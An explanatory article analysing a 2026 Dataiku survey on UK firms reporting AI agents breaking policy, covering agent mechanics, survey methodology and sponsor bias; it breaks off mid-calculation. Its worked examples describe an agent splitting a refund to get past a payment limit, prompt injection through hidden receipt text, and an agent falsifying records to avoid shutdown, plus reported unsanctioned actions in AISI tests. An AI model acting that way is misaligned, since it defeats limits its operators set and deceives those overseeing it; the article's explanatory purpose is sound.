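# The September 2026 survey in which over half of UK firms reported a rogue AI agent

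## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to say that one has gone rogue?

In September 2026 the software company Dataiku published a survey of chief information officers (CIOs), the executives responsible for their organisations' information technology. Of those in the UK, 53% reported that an AI agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. Headlines described this as an agent going rogue. Cawley (2026) covered the survey for the website TechRadar in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, and The News International published *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) the same day.

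An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Much of what a firm would count as a broken policy results from the way an agent turns a request into an action, although the word "rogue" suggests a machine with plans of its own.

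### From a request to an action

A chatbot only answers. A customer who asks a retailer's chatbot about a cracked kettle gets a paragraph on how to return it, and then a person has to do something with the paragraph. An agent at the same retailer can look up the order and pay the money back. Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), describes the difference as a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at what happened, adjusts the plan and goes round again, until it has finished or needs a person's input. (Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in agents.)

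Suppose, to invent an example, that a retailer lets its refund agent pay out up to £100 and wants a member of staff to approve anything larger. A case might run like this:

1. The agent receives a goal. Part of it comes from the retailer as standing instructions: settle refund requests under the returns policy, and pass anything above £100 to staff. The rest comes from the customer, who writes that a £64 kettle arrived cracked.
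2. The model takes in all of this text and chooses an action. It produces a request, in a format that other software can read, to look up the order.
3. The retailer's systems carry out the request, provided that the agent's account has permission to make it.
4. The result goes back to the model as more text: one kettle, £64, delivered nine days ago.
5. The model chooses the next action in the light of that result, say a refund of £64, and after that a message to the customer. The loop ends when the case closes, when the agent hands it to a person, or when it reaches a preset limit such as a maximum number of steps.

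Nobody wrote that sequence out in advance. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 engineering guide published by Anthropic and written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs the steps. It calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have fixed the path in code. Other people use "agent" more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop to reach a goal, but adds that rival definitions are almost endless outside the trade. So a CIO who answers a question about "agents" may have in mind anything from the refund agent above to a fairly rigid script that includes a language model.

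An agent's permissions are the systems, data and actions available to its account. In Anthropic's products, users can allow each action automatically, require approval for it, or block it. A manager who says that the refund agent has a £100 limit could be describing either of two arrangements. The limit may be a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model has to apply and weigh against everything else it has been given, for every refund. Or the payment system may reject any refund above £100 from the agent's account, so that a misreading by the model cannot cause a larger payment.

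### Where the refund agent can break policy

A policy violation is an action by an agent that breaks a rule its organisation has set, whatever the cause. Violations can arise at any step of the loop.

The instructions may be incomplete, or the model may fail to apply them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance for businesses from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, describes a case similar to the invented one, in which a refund agent does not always take the firm's extended returns policy into account. The model may also fill a gap in its knowledge with something plausible but false, which engineers call hallucination.

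Permissions are the first risk in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote with agencies from four other countries. According to the guidance, organisations often grant access too broadly at the design stage, and some systems check permissions only once, at start-up, so outdated permissions stay in force. In one of its scenarios, an attacker breaks into an outside scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, uses the agent's access to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

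Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. *Taming the AI Agent Wild West* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on how a 1% error rate compounds over a plan of 5,000 steps. A refund takes far fewer steps, but if each one goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a six-step case still contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. At 1,000 cases a week, roughly 59 would contain an error. Many of those errors would break no policy, and the agent might catch some of them on its next pass.

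Testing helps less than it would with ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because the model's output involves chance and partly because the surrounding information changes. A retailer that has watched its agent handle fifty cracked kettles correctly has good evidence, but no guarantee, that it will handle the next one correctly.

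### Four meanings of "rogue"

The press and software vendors use "rogue agent" for an agent that acts outside what its organisation allows. The term does not imply intent. People apply it to at least four situations, and the refund agent could end up in any of them.

One is an error within the agent's permissions. For example, a customer who bought a toaster on 4 March asks for a refund on 17 April, two weeks after the 30-day return window closed. The agent reads "04/03" as 3 April and refunds £80. Its account was authorised to make that payment, and the amount was under the limit. A human clerk could have made the same mistake. The refund still breaks the returns policy, as would refusing a customer who was within the window.

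An agent can also do something that the retailer did not want it to do at all. Suppose a customer wants £240 back for a coat and the payment system rejects the refund. The agent sends three refunds of £80, each of which passes the check, and closes the case. The retailer set the limit so that a member of staff would be involved in large refunds, and the agent has met its goal in a way that defeats that purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. Something similar seems to have happened in practice in August, when, according to the Directorate (2026), an AI assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class.

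In a separate kind of case, an outsider manipulates the agent, usually through prompt injection. The outsider places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. In the refund example, the customer might attach a receipt with a line in white type on a white background, claiming that a supervisor has approved a payment of £900. The retailer's instructions, the customer's letter and the receipt all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to identify which of them carries authority. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors live traffic for them and has outside testers attempt them, but it says that even together these measures do not guarantee protection. If the payment system itself enforces the £100 limit, the £900 payment fails even if the agent accepts the false approval, and the fraudster can obtain no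 more than £100 at a time.

An agent that a fraudster has deceived is close to what the security agencies mean by "rogue", though the word is a little odd for it. Their guidance lists "rogue agents" among the risks of systems in which several agents work together. In such a case, an attacker compromises one agent, which then spreads false information to the others and exploits their trust.

The remaining meaning of "rogue" is a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. TechRadar alluded to this when it ran its story with the line "Don't say Skynet", after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Suppose the refund agent reads in a memo that managers will switch it off if its error rate passes 2%, and starts recording its failed cases as successes to stay in service, though nobody asked it to protect itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners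 treat such behaviour as a real risk, and write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which can include misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown.

It is hard to recognise from outside, though. An agent might falsify the same records simply because its training rewarded closed cases, which would again be specification gaming. Real incidents are ambiguous in the same way. In 2026, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But the agents may have been overreaching to solve the challenge rather than pursuing a private aim.

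The event in Dataiku's survey was a policy violation that affected the business or its customers, so a CIO could truthfully report one after the late toaster, the coat in three instalments, the forged receipt or the doctored records. The retailer could fix the toaster problem with a clearer date format and the coat problem with a limit per customer instead of per payment, but a model that hides its failures is mostly a problem for the company that trained it. Ordinary errors and overreach probably account for most violations, since they need neither an attacker nor a hidden aim, but the 53% figure isn't broken down by cause, so it can't confirm this.

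Under this definition, an agent has gone rogue only if it has broken a rule. A retailer that never set a refund limit therefore cannot have an agent that exceeds it, while a retailer with many rules for its agents will have far more violations to report. An agent that correctly applies a bad policy, and so denies customers money they are owed, would not count as rogue either.

### What large firms use agents for, and what a CIO can know

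The invented retailer is realistic. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority told UK businesses that they might already be using agents for tasks such as customer queries, refunds, product recommendations and marketing campaigns. Agents can also file expenses, approve purchases and install software updates within a firm. *State of AI in the Enterprise*, a 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 74% of respondents expected their companies to be making at least moderate use of agents by 2027. About 80% of the organisations lacked mature controls for them, such as clear boundaries on what an agent may decide alone. The more recent *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said that their AI could act on its own.

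In a large firm, the CIO tends to be responsible for keeping track of AI agents. According to IMD, this involves keeping an inventory of every agent and the data it touches, monitoring agents continuously, setting rules for approving new ones, and naming people to supervise them day to day. For Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*, an earlier survey, the Harris Poll interviewed CIOs at companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. CIOs at companies that large do not supervise the agents personally, and they hear about a misbehaving one from an incident report, an audit or a colleague in another department.

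A CIO should therefore have a fair idea of which agents the IT department bought or built, and of any incident serious enough for someone to write it up. The causes of an incident are harder to identify. The fraudulent receipt leaves a record of an ordinary refund from an authorised account, and the security agencies warn that such logs can look legitimate and delay detection. IT Brief New Zealand, reporting on UK CIOs, said that when nobody monitors its agents, a firm may be unable to work out after an incident which automated process changed the data.

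Some agents never reach the CIO's inventory. Tools for building agents are now easy enough for staff in any department to make their own. Dataiku uses the term "agent sprawl" for the creation of agents across an organisation faster than anyone registers, checks or supervises them. At the invented retailer, a branch manager might set up an agent that emails goodwill vouchers to unhappy customers. If it sends two hundred vouchers to the wrong mailing list, the CIO may hear about it weeks later as a marketing mistake, or not at all.

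## What did the survey ask, and what did it find?

The 53% comes from a survey paid for by Dataiku, a company that sells software for building, running and supervising AI systems in large organisations. The Harris Poll, a polling firm, questioned 685 CIOs in 2026 in eight countries: the UK, France, Germany, the US, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The News International reported four results for the UK but gave a figure for all eight countries for only one of them. A fifth result, 81%, appears in the title of Dataiku's announcement and covers the eight countries together. Dashes mark figures missing from the coverage.

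| What the CIOs reported | UK | All eight countries | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 53% | 31% | Event |
| They could produce an audit trail of what an agent did | 49% | – | Ability |
| They would need more than 24 hours to detect a rogue agent | 68% | – | Ability (an estimate) |
| Agent sprawl is a challenge | 87% | – | Opinion |
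| They have lost oversight of their own agents | – | 81% | Unclear |

### The four UK results

A policy violation counted towards the 53% only if it affected the business or its customers. At the invented retailer, a forged receipt for £900 would not count if the payment system rejected the refund and nothing else happened. The £80 refund on the late toaster would count on a literal reading, since the retailer lost money. But a CIO might not consider an £80 loss an effect on the business, and The News International mentions no minimum cost. It also gives no time period, so it is unclear whether the CIOs were asked about the past year or any time.

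The 53% is a share of CIOs, so it doesn't measure how many incidents there were. A firm whose agent made one bad refund counts the same as a firm whose agents mishandled thousands of accounts. The News International did not make this distinction in its subheading, which described UK firms as reporting far more "rogue AI incidents" than the worldwide average.

That average of 31% includes the UK, so the gap between the UK's 53% and the figure for the other seven countries is slightly wider than it suggests. If the Harris Poll questioned equal numbers in each country, about 86 of the 685 CIOs were in the UK, and about 46 of those reported a violation. Across the whole survey, 31% is about 212 CIOs, which leaves 166 of the 599 outside the UK, or 28%. The coverage doesn't give the actual number of UK respondents, but the estimate barely depends on it. With 75, the number that MSP Channel's *UK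 CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* gives for Dataiku's earlier survey, the share elsewhere is still 28%.

Of the UK CIOs, 49% said they could produce an audit trail, a record from which someone can later establish what an agent did, with what data and on whose authority. For the forged receipt, the record would have to include the text of the receipt as the agent received it, because the payment itself looks like any other refund. The 49% figure reflects the CIOs' judgement of their own organisations and, like the remaining UK results, does not record events. It is unclear whether they had to be able to produce an audit trail for every agent or only for some. The retailer's CIO could truthfully answer yes with the refund agent in mind, and no after remembering the branch manager's agent that emails vouchers.

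The 68% figure is based on CIOs' estimates of how long detection would take. In a day of continuous work, the retailer's agent would handle about 140 refund cases, at 1,000 a week, before anyone noticed a problem. But the estimates depend on what kind of agent the CIOs had in mind. The News International calls it a "malicious AI", which suggests an agent that is under an attacker's control or has bad intentions. Such an agent might stay hidden for days, while one that wrongly refuses refunds could be discovered within the hour, when the first customer complains. Without the exact wording of the question, it is unclear which kind of agent the 68% refers to.

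The survey contains some evidence that firms can reconstruct incidents they would be slow to notice. The 49% and the 68% add up to 117%, so if all the UK CIOs answered both questions, at least 17% of them could produce an audit trail but expected to need more than a day to detect a rogue agent.

The 87% of CIOs who agreed that agent sprawl is a challenge were giving an opinion, and theirs is the weakest of the four figures as evidence of trouble. The word "sprawl" already implies a problem, so it's easy to agree that it's a challenge. A CIO could have agreed whether their firm had a thousand unregistered agents, a dozen, or none yet but expected some.

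The News International concluded that British organisations have a unique governance problem. Of the four results, only the 53% has a counterpart figure that allows a comparison with other countries. French or Japanese CIOs may be just as slow to detect a rogue agent, or slower. The higher rate of reported violations could have causes other than bad governance, such as heavier use of agents or better records of what they do.

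### The 81%

Dataiku published the survey on 24 September under the title *81% of Global CIOs Say They Have Lost Oversight of Their Own AI Agents*. In May, it had made a similar announcement that 78% of chief executives said they could lose their job and their company because of AI.

It is unclear what a CIO had to answer to count towards the 81%. The Harris Poll may have asked directly whether CIOs had lost oversight of their agents, or Dataiku may have applied that description to the answers to a narrower question. The two approaches could give very different figures. *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 23% of UK CIOs in Dataiku's earlier survey said they could monitor all of their agents in real time. A press release could describe the other 77% as having lost oversight, although a CIO who monitors nineteen agents out of twenty would be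 among them. "Lost" also implies that the CIOs once had oversight, which may not be true at firms where staff built agents before anyone thought of registering them.

Far more CIOs said they had lost oversight of their agents (81%) than reported a policy violation with an effect (31%). If both figures cover the same 685 CIOs, then at least half of them said they had lost oversight but did not report such a violation, because the 81% and the 69% who reported none must overlap by at least 50 percentage points. Perhaps poor oversight often does no harm, or hasn't yet. Or perhaps some of these CIOs had violations they didn't know about, as one would expect if they had lost oversight. We can't tell from these two percentages which explanation is right.

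The coverage also omits the fieldwork dates and how large a company had to be for its CIO to take part. The News International gives only the year, 2026. The dates matter more than usual because firms are adopting agents quickly, so a survey from the spring would describe a different situation from one in September.

### How the agents "went rogue"

The title of Dataiku's announcement didn't mention the UK or rogue agents, but news headlines three days later included both. TechRadar published Cawley's article at 06:00 UTC on 27 September, with a headline stating that over half of UK firms said an agent had "gone rogue on them" and had affected their business or their customers. The News International followed at 07:19 with a shorter headline that left out the effect on businesses or customers.

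Both headlines used "rogue" in place of "broke company policy". It is unclear whether Cawley chose the word or took it from Dataiku's material, possibly from a question about detecting rogue agents. The word is defensible as trade jargon, but most headline readers do not know the jargon and would probably not guess that it could cover the late toaster case.

The News International's article first describes the result accurately, as agents breaking company policy. Two paragraphs later it calls these events "rogue AI cases", and in the next sentence it says the CIOs are worried about a "malicious AI", though an agent can break policy without malice.

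The change from "CIOs" to "firms" is smaller. The Harris Poll presumably asked the CIOs about their organisations, and a CIO can reasonably answer for one. But "over half of UK firms" sounds like it describes British business in general, and most British businesses are too small to have a CIO. If Dataiku used a revenue threshold close to the $500 million of its earlier survey, the result covers only a small group of very large companies. Both headlines still kept the word "say", which shows that the 53% is self-reported.

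### The product launched the same day

Dataiku's list of announcements for 24 September also includes the launch of Agent Management, a product for tracking and supervising AI agents. Dataiku (2026) had already announced the product on 9 March and opened an early access programme that day. LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026), an article in the French trade press, described Dataiku on 28 September as still preparing the general release. So the company timed its second announcement of the product to coincide with a survey about the problem it addresses.

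According to *Dataiku launches cross-platform AI agent management tool* (Sugue, 2026), the software first connects to and scans the platforms on which firms commonly build agents, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake and Dataiku itself. It then compiles a single list of the agents, with the models and tools each one relies on. Managers can query the list in plain language, for example to find agents that nobody monitors or that cost more than they bring in.

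The system tracks agents more closely if they deal with customers, sensitive information or live transactions. The retailer's refund agent would meet at least two of these criteria. The system records whether someone has certified these agents, which risks they carry, and when they are due for testing, so that managers, auditors and regulators can review the evidence. Dataiku's *Agent Management*, the product's web page, also lists alerts for when a measure such as an agent's health or cost moves outside its expected range, and a central control for stopping an agent.

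These features closely match the survey results. The inventory addresses agent sprawl, which 87% of the UK CIOs called a challenge. The alerts are meant to speed up detection, and the records should help a firm that would struggle to explain an agent's behaviour to an auditor. A company that has spent months building a product for a problem will naturally ask customers about it. Dataiku therefore had a commercial reason to choose questions on which CIOs would report difficulties, and to put the most alarming answer in the title, though this doesn't make the CIOs' answers false.

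The product probably can't discover every agent, wherever it was built, though Dataiku advertises that it can. For agents outside the listed platforms, it relies on OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software uses to report its own activity, and someone has to set up that reporting first. If the branch manager built the voucher agent with a tool the retailer's IT department doesn't know about, the scan could miss it.

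Finding the refund agent would not prevent a bad refund either. A scheduled test might reveal that the agent accepts forged receipts, and a manager could then switch it off or have someone change its instructions. Until then, only a limit in the payment system would cap the losses.

Sugue reported on 2 October that general release would come that month. Customers will pay an annual fee for each installation and a further charge for each agent they monitor, though Dataiku had not disclosed the amounts. Dataiku would therefore earn more from a firm with severe agent sprawl than from one with a few well-kept agents. According to LeMagIT, Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, thinks Dataiku has real advantages in this market but still has to make the most of them.

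### Dataiku's reading of the results

Faye Murray, Dataiku's field chief data officer, argued that the survey's figures on policy violations show that monitoring alone is not enough. Murray thinks a firm has to decide who is accountable for an agent as part of deploying it, rather than after something has gone wrong.

The advice is sensible, but the 53% figure doesn't prove it right. A test of whether monitoring is enough would compare firms that monitor their agents closely with firms that don't, then check whether naming an accountable person reduces violations further. The published figures include no such comparison. Firms that monitor closely might report more violations because they notice more of them.

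Florian Douetteau, Dataiku's chief executive and co-founder, blamed the technology industry, saying vendors have let companies believe that an AI system can run on its own and have not told them it needs managing. This may well be true, and it is unusual for a software vendor to say so, although Dataiku sells a product for managing such systems. The coverage reports no results on what vendors told the CIOs or what the CIOs believed when they bought their agents.

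At the product's launch, Douetteau explained the lack of oversight more simply, saying that teams had built agents faster than anyone could count them. Douetteau said a bank can tell you exactly how many servers it has, but if you ask about its agents, "you get a shrug or a guess". In support, Dataiku cited IBM research in which under 20% of organisations had an up-to-date list of all the AI they use.

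Douetteau also distinguished between observing an agent and deciding whether it should keep running, and said that most companies cannot do the latter with their current setup. Dataiku had drawn the same distinction when it introduced Agent Management in March, six months before publishing the survey. It argued then that most monitoring tools show only whether an agent is running, and that an agent can work perfectly in technical terms while failing the business. The refund agent might process every case without a fault and still cost the retailer more than the clerks it replaced. A firm may reasonably want to know that, but it is a question of value for money, and an agent can be poor value without ever breaking a policy.

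## Does the result show that over half of UK firms have been affected?

Over half of UK firms can't have had an AI agent break their rules, because only about a third use any AI, according to official figures. The survey is better evidence for the narrower claim that roughly half of the UK's largest companies have had a violation with some effect. Even that claim depends on the answers of perhaps 40 people, who may not have heard about everything their agents did.

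### Which companies the CIOs represent

The September survey probably covered only very large companies, as Dataiku's other surveys did. The CIO survey that Dataiku (2026) published in February was limited to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million or a regional equivalent. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* describes another Harris Poll for Dataiku, which surveyed 812 senior data executives in August 2025 at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

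The UK has more than five million private businesses, most with no employees apart from the owner. Only about 8,000 employ 250 people or more, and a firm with 250 staff would need revenue of $2 million per employee to reach $500 million. So probably fewer than 2,000 UK companies qualified for the survey, which is less than one in every 2,000 businesses.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks businesses of all sizes whether they use AI. In June 2026, 35% of those with ten or more employees said they did, and 18% used large language models, which most agents are built on. Only 10% of the businesses that used AI said they used it extensively. *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), another set of official statistics, describes AI use as established but not widespread.

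These ONS results do not count agents separately. The best official source on agents is an older telephone survey of 3,500 businesses with at least five employees, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those had agentic AI, or about 1% of all the businesses. Adoption has grown a lot since then, but even a tenfold rise would bring the share with agents to only 11%.

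The table also includes an earlier result from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), which covers businesses of every size.

| Survey | Date | Businesses covered | Share using any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | 5 or more employees | 16% |
| DSIT | February to May 2025 | Large businesses only | 36% |
| ONS | Late December 2025 | All sizes | 25% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 0 to 9 employees | 28% |
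| ONS | June 2026 | 10 or more employees | 35% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 250 or more employees | 49% |

In the last row, only 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees reported using any AI, which is puzzling because 53% of the UK CIOs reported a violation by an agent. The gap is even larger with Dataiku's earlier survey, in which, according to Salivio, 92% of the UK CIOs said that agents were already embedded in business-critical workflows.

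Some of this gap must come from size, since a company with revenue of $500 million usually has far more than 250 staff, and some probably comes from who answers. The ONS cites a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, in which 71% of UK firms used AI, according to a survey of senior executives. The ONS explains that executives tend to report whether their firm uses AI anywhere, while lower estimates come from asking about direct use by workers or particular parts of the business. Large businesses were also much more likely than small ones to tell the ONS that they were unsure how extensively they used AI. A CIO may know about agents that the person filling in a government questionnaire does not.

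Even with the executives' figure, the headline isn't plausible if taken literally. If 71% of UK firms use AI, three-quarters of those firms would need to have had a misbehaving agent for the total to reach 53% of all firms. Most AI users didn't have agents in 2025, and 84% of AI users told DSIT that a person checked what the AI produced or had at least some input into it.

The 53% is a percentage of CIOs at very large companies. One could defend the headline by arguing that readers of the business technology press know that a survey of CIOs covers big companies. The figure is also worth caring about because big companies matter more than their number suggests. A bank or a supermarket chain has millions of customers, so one faulty agent there could harm more people than faulty agents at a thousand corner shops.

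The 53% figure may not apply to all large UK companies, because The Harris Poll may have asked only CIOs whose companies already used agents. If 92% of large UK companies have agents, as the earlier survey suggests, then 53% of those would be 49% of all large UK companies, just under half.

### The margin of error

If the September survey had 75 UK respondents, as the earlier one did, about 40 of them reported a violation. If three of those 40 had answered no, the result would have been 49%, which is less than half.

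Statisticians usually express this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.53 and *n* = 75, the square root is about 0.058 and the margin is 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from 42% to 64%. If a pollster drew many random samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

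The survey does not reliably show that over half of eligible CIOs could have reported a violation. Even if exactly half could have, a random sample of 75 would include 40 or more of them about a third of the time.

The number of UK respondents may have been somewhat higher than 75. Dataiku's note on the earlier survey's method lists eight countries but gives interview numbers for nine, including 75 interviews in Australia. Without Australia, that survey had 525 respondents. If the Harris Poll kept the same proportions in September and interviewed 685 people in the other eight countries, about 98 of them were in the UK.

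| UK respondents | Basis for the number | CIOs reporting a violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Same as in the earlier survey | 40 | 42% to 64% |
| 98 | Earlier proportions, scaled up to 685 | 52 | 43% to 63% |
| 685 | Every respondent in the survey, for scale | 363 | 49% to 57% |

If respondents were split equally between the eight countries, 86 would be from the UK, which falls between the top two rows. The bottom row is impossible because the survey covered seven other countries, but even its interval extends just below half. The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample, but this makes little difference with 75 respondents. If the UK had only 1,000 eligible CIOs, the margin would shrink from 11.3 points to 10.9.

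Even a share at the lower end of the interval, 42%, would be a serious problem. If the sample was sound and the answers were accurate, at least two in five large UK companies have probably had a violation that affected the business or its customers.

### How pollsters find CIOs

The calculation assumes random sampling, in which every eligible CIO has the same chance of selection. The Harris Poll conducted the earlier survey online, and online surveys of executives rarely use random sampling. Typically, a research company keeps a panel of people who have agreed to answer surveys in return for money or points. It invites members whose profiles list a suitable job, asks screening questions about their title and their company's revenue, and closes the survey in each country when it has enough responses.

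Dataiku did not explain in its note how the Harris Poll recruited the CIOs, but the numbers of interviews in each country look like targets set in advance: 100 in the US, 75 each in the UK, France, Germany and Australia, 60 each in the United Arab Emirates and Japan, and 40 each in South Korea and Singapore.

A panel can produce a misleading result in ways that the formula doesn't measure and a larger sample wouldn't fix. Compared with other CIOs, those who find time for paid surveys may work at companies with less demanding systems, or may be more interested in AI and have more agents that could go wrong.

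Some respondents may not be CIOs. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 12% of the under-30s in an online survey of volunteers claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Such false claims distort results most when the real group is tiny. If one in every 1,000 panel members is a CIO and two others pretend to be, two-thirds of the apparent CIOs are fake.

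Good research companies know about this and check respondents' identities. The software company Salesforce surveyed 200 CIOs in 24 countries with the help of NewtonX, which specialises in finding professionals for research. The survey was double-blind, which normally means respondents don't know who is paying and the client doesn't know who the respondents are. The Harris Poll may have taken similar precautions for Dataiku.

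DSIT's contractors, by contrast, started from a commercial database of UK businesses, telephoned them and asked for the person responsible for technology. Before the interview, they checked that this person knew what technology the business used. They later weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size and sector. This method has gaps, and DSIT acknowledges that it misses "shadow AI", which staff use without their employer's approval. But it gives some reason to think that the sample resembles UK businesses in general. Nobody outside Dataiku and the Harris Poll can judge how well the CIOs in the September survey represent even large companies, so the range of 42% to 64% is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

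### What the CIOs counted and what they knew

Even with a perfect sample, the answers could be wrong, because the CIOs mostly hadn't seen the events they were reporting, and the description of those events was open to broad interpretation.

A company could answer yes because of a single qualifying violation, so the result depends heavily on how many agents each company has. Suppose a company runs 150 agents, and each independently has a 1-in-200 chance per year of a violation that affects someone. The chance of at least one such violation in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰, or 53%. Half of all large companies could therefore answer yes after a year in which 99.5% of their agents committed no such violation.

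The published description also set no minimum for the effect, though readers of "over half of UK firms affected" will probably picture something serious.

Poor records push the figure down, because CIOs can report only the violations they have heard about. In the earlier survey, 54% of CIOs across all countries told Dataiku they had discovered shadow AI in their organisations, and only 25% reported full real-time visibility of all the agents they were running. In the UK, according to Salivio, 84% agreed that employees were creating agents and apps faster than IT teams could govern them. Official ONS figures show a similar pattern for AI in general, with 55% of employees using it for work or education and 35% of businesses reporting that they use it. The ONS suggests that some employees may be using AI tools independently.

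Even when a CIO hears about an incident, someone has to trace it to an agent. Only 49% of the UK CIOs said they could produce an audit trail, so firms may have recorded some violations as something else, such as ordinary fraud.

CIOs also have personal reasons to say little about failures. In the earlier survey, 74% told Dataiku that their role would be at risk if AI didn't bring measurable business gains within two years. Anonymity would weaken this motive, but some people dislike admitting a failure even when no one can identify them.

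Loose wording could push the figure up. A CIO might count a chatbot that gave a customer bad advice but took no action in any other system. Another might count an employee who pasted customer records into an AI tool, even though the employee broke the policy. If the question had no time limit, a failed trial from two years ago would count. And if the Harris Poll presented the violation as a statement to agree or disagree with, some CIOs would have agreed out of habit, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

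A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Let *T* be the true share of companies that have had a violation, *s* the share of those companies whose CIOs report it, and *f* the share of the other companies whose CIOs report one by mistake. The survey would then find

*sT* + *f*(1 − *T*).

Setting this equal to 53% gives very different true shares for different error rates. If a quarter of CIOs at affected companies miss the problem and none at unaffected companies wrongly says yes, *T* is 71%. If none misses it, but one in five at unaffected companies wrongly says yes, *T* is 41%. With both errors, it is 60%. These error rates are invented, but none is extreme, and they change the answer by about as much as the sampling error does.

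Which error is larger probably depends on how serious an incident must be to count as a violation. If mistakes as small as the £80 refund on the late toaster count, the true share of large companies affected is likely to be well above 53%, because CIOs never hear about most such mistakes. If only violations that cost a lot of money or harmed many customers count, the true share could easily be well below 53%, because CIOs are less likely to miss those and the published description also allowed much smaller incidents.

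### What a sponsor can influence

Dataiku paid for the survey and announced it on the day it launched a product for supervising agents. It has used this approach several times. In the August 2025 survey, 95% of data leaders lacked full visibility into AI decision-making. The February announcement led with the 74% of CIOs who regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform, then gave more than twenty percentages, most about risks, regrets or pressure. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), a survey of chief executives, 81% of those in the US said their role was on the line if AI failed. Dataiku's announcement directed readers to its own website for the full report.

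Other companies that sell software for controlling AI also publish surveys about problems with AI. Eight days before Dataiku's September announcement, Collibra (2026) published a Harris Poll survey of more than 300 people in the US. According to its title, 72% of technology decision-makers felt that AI initiatives were falling short.

A sponsor can influence results like these through question wording alone, without anyone inventing an answer. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of people asked whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes, though the two questions are nearly equivalent. A CIO might likewise say yes to "Has an AI agent ever acted outside company policy?" and no to "Has an AI agent caused a reportable incident?"

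Much of the research on sponsorship comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Standard checks of the studies' quality did not explain the difference. A poll of executives differs greatly from a drug trial, but a sponsor of either can decide what to measure and which results to emphasise, and those decisions can slant even a technically competent study.

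The Harris Poll's involvement guards against some problems. An established pollster works for many clients and would lose business if it invented respondents or miscounted their answers, and it has reason to object to a grossly leading question. For the earlier survey, Dataiku published the dates, the eligibility rules and the number of interviews in each country. But a pollster can't easily make a client pay for questions the client doesn't want to ask, such as how much the worst violation cost or how many agents ran all year without a violation. It also doesn't normally decide which percentage goes in the client's title.

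Commissioning a survey is not a fault in itself. DSIT commissioned its survey too, from IFF Research and Technopolis, and the government has an interest in the subject because it wants businesses to adopt AI. But DSIT published more about its survey. Beneath its charts it gives details such as the question wording and the number of businesses that answered, and it explains who the survey left out. Readers who distrust the government's motives can therefore check whether a question was leading, which they can't yet do for the 53%.

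Dataiku's 53% figure from the September survey is less suspect than its 81% figure, because a CIO needed to have an incident in mind to report one truthfully. Most CIOs across the eight countries had nothing to report, and a sponsor that only wanted to create alarm would probably not have settled for a question with that result.

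## Why did UK technology chiefs report more trouble than those elsewhere?

The gap between 53% in the UK and 31% across all eight countries is too wide to be sampling error. Weak supervision doesn't explain it well either, because UK companies in Dataiku's earlier survey monitored their agents about as closely as companies elsewhere. My best guess is a mixture of UK companies running more agents and UK CIOs reporting more of what goes wrong, but no published figure tests either idea directly.

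### Could the gap be chance?

Without the UK's own answers, the 31% falls to about 28%, so the fair comparison is between 53% and 28%. If 75 of the CIOs were in the UK and 610 elsewhere, the test for chance goes as follows:

1. The gap is 53 − 28 = 25 percentage points.
2. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, is √(0.53 × 0.47/75 + 0.28 × 0.72/610), or about 6 points.
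3. The gap is about four times its standard error.

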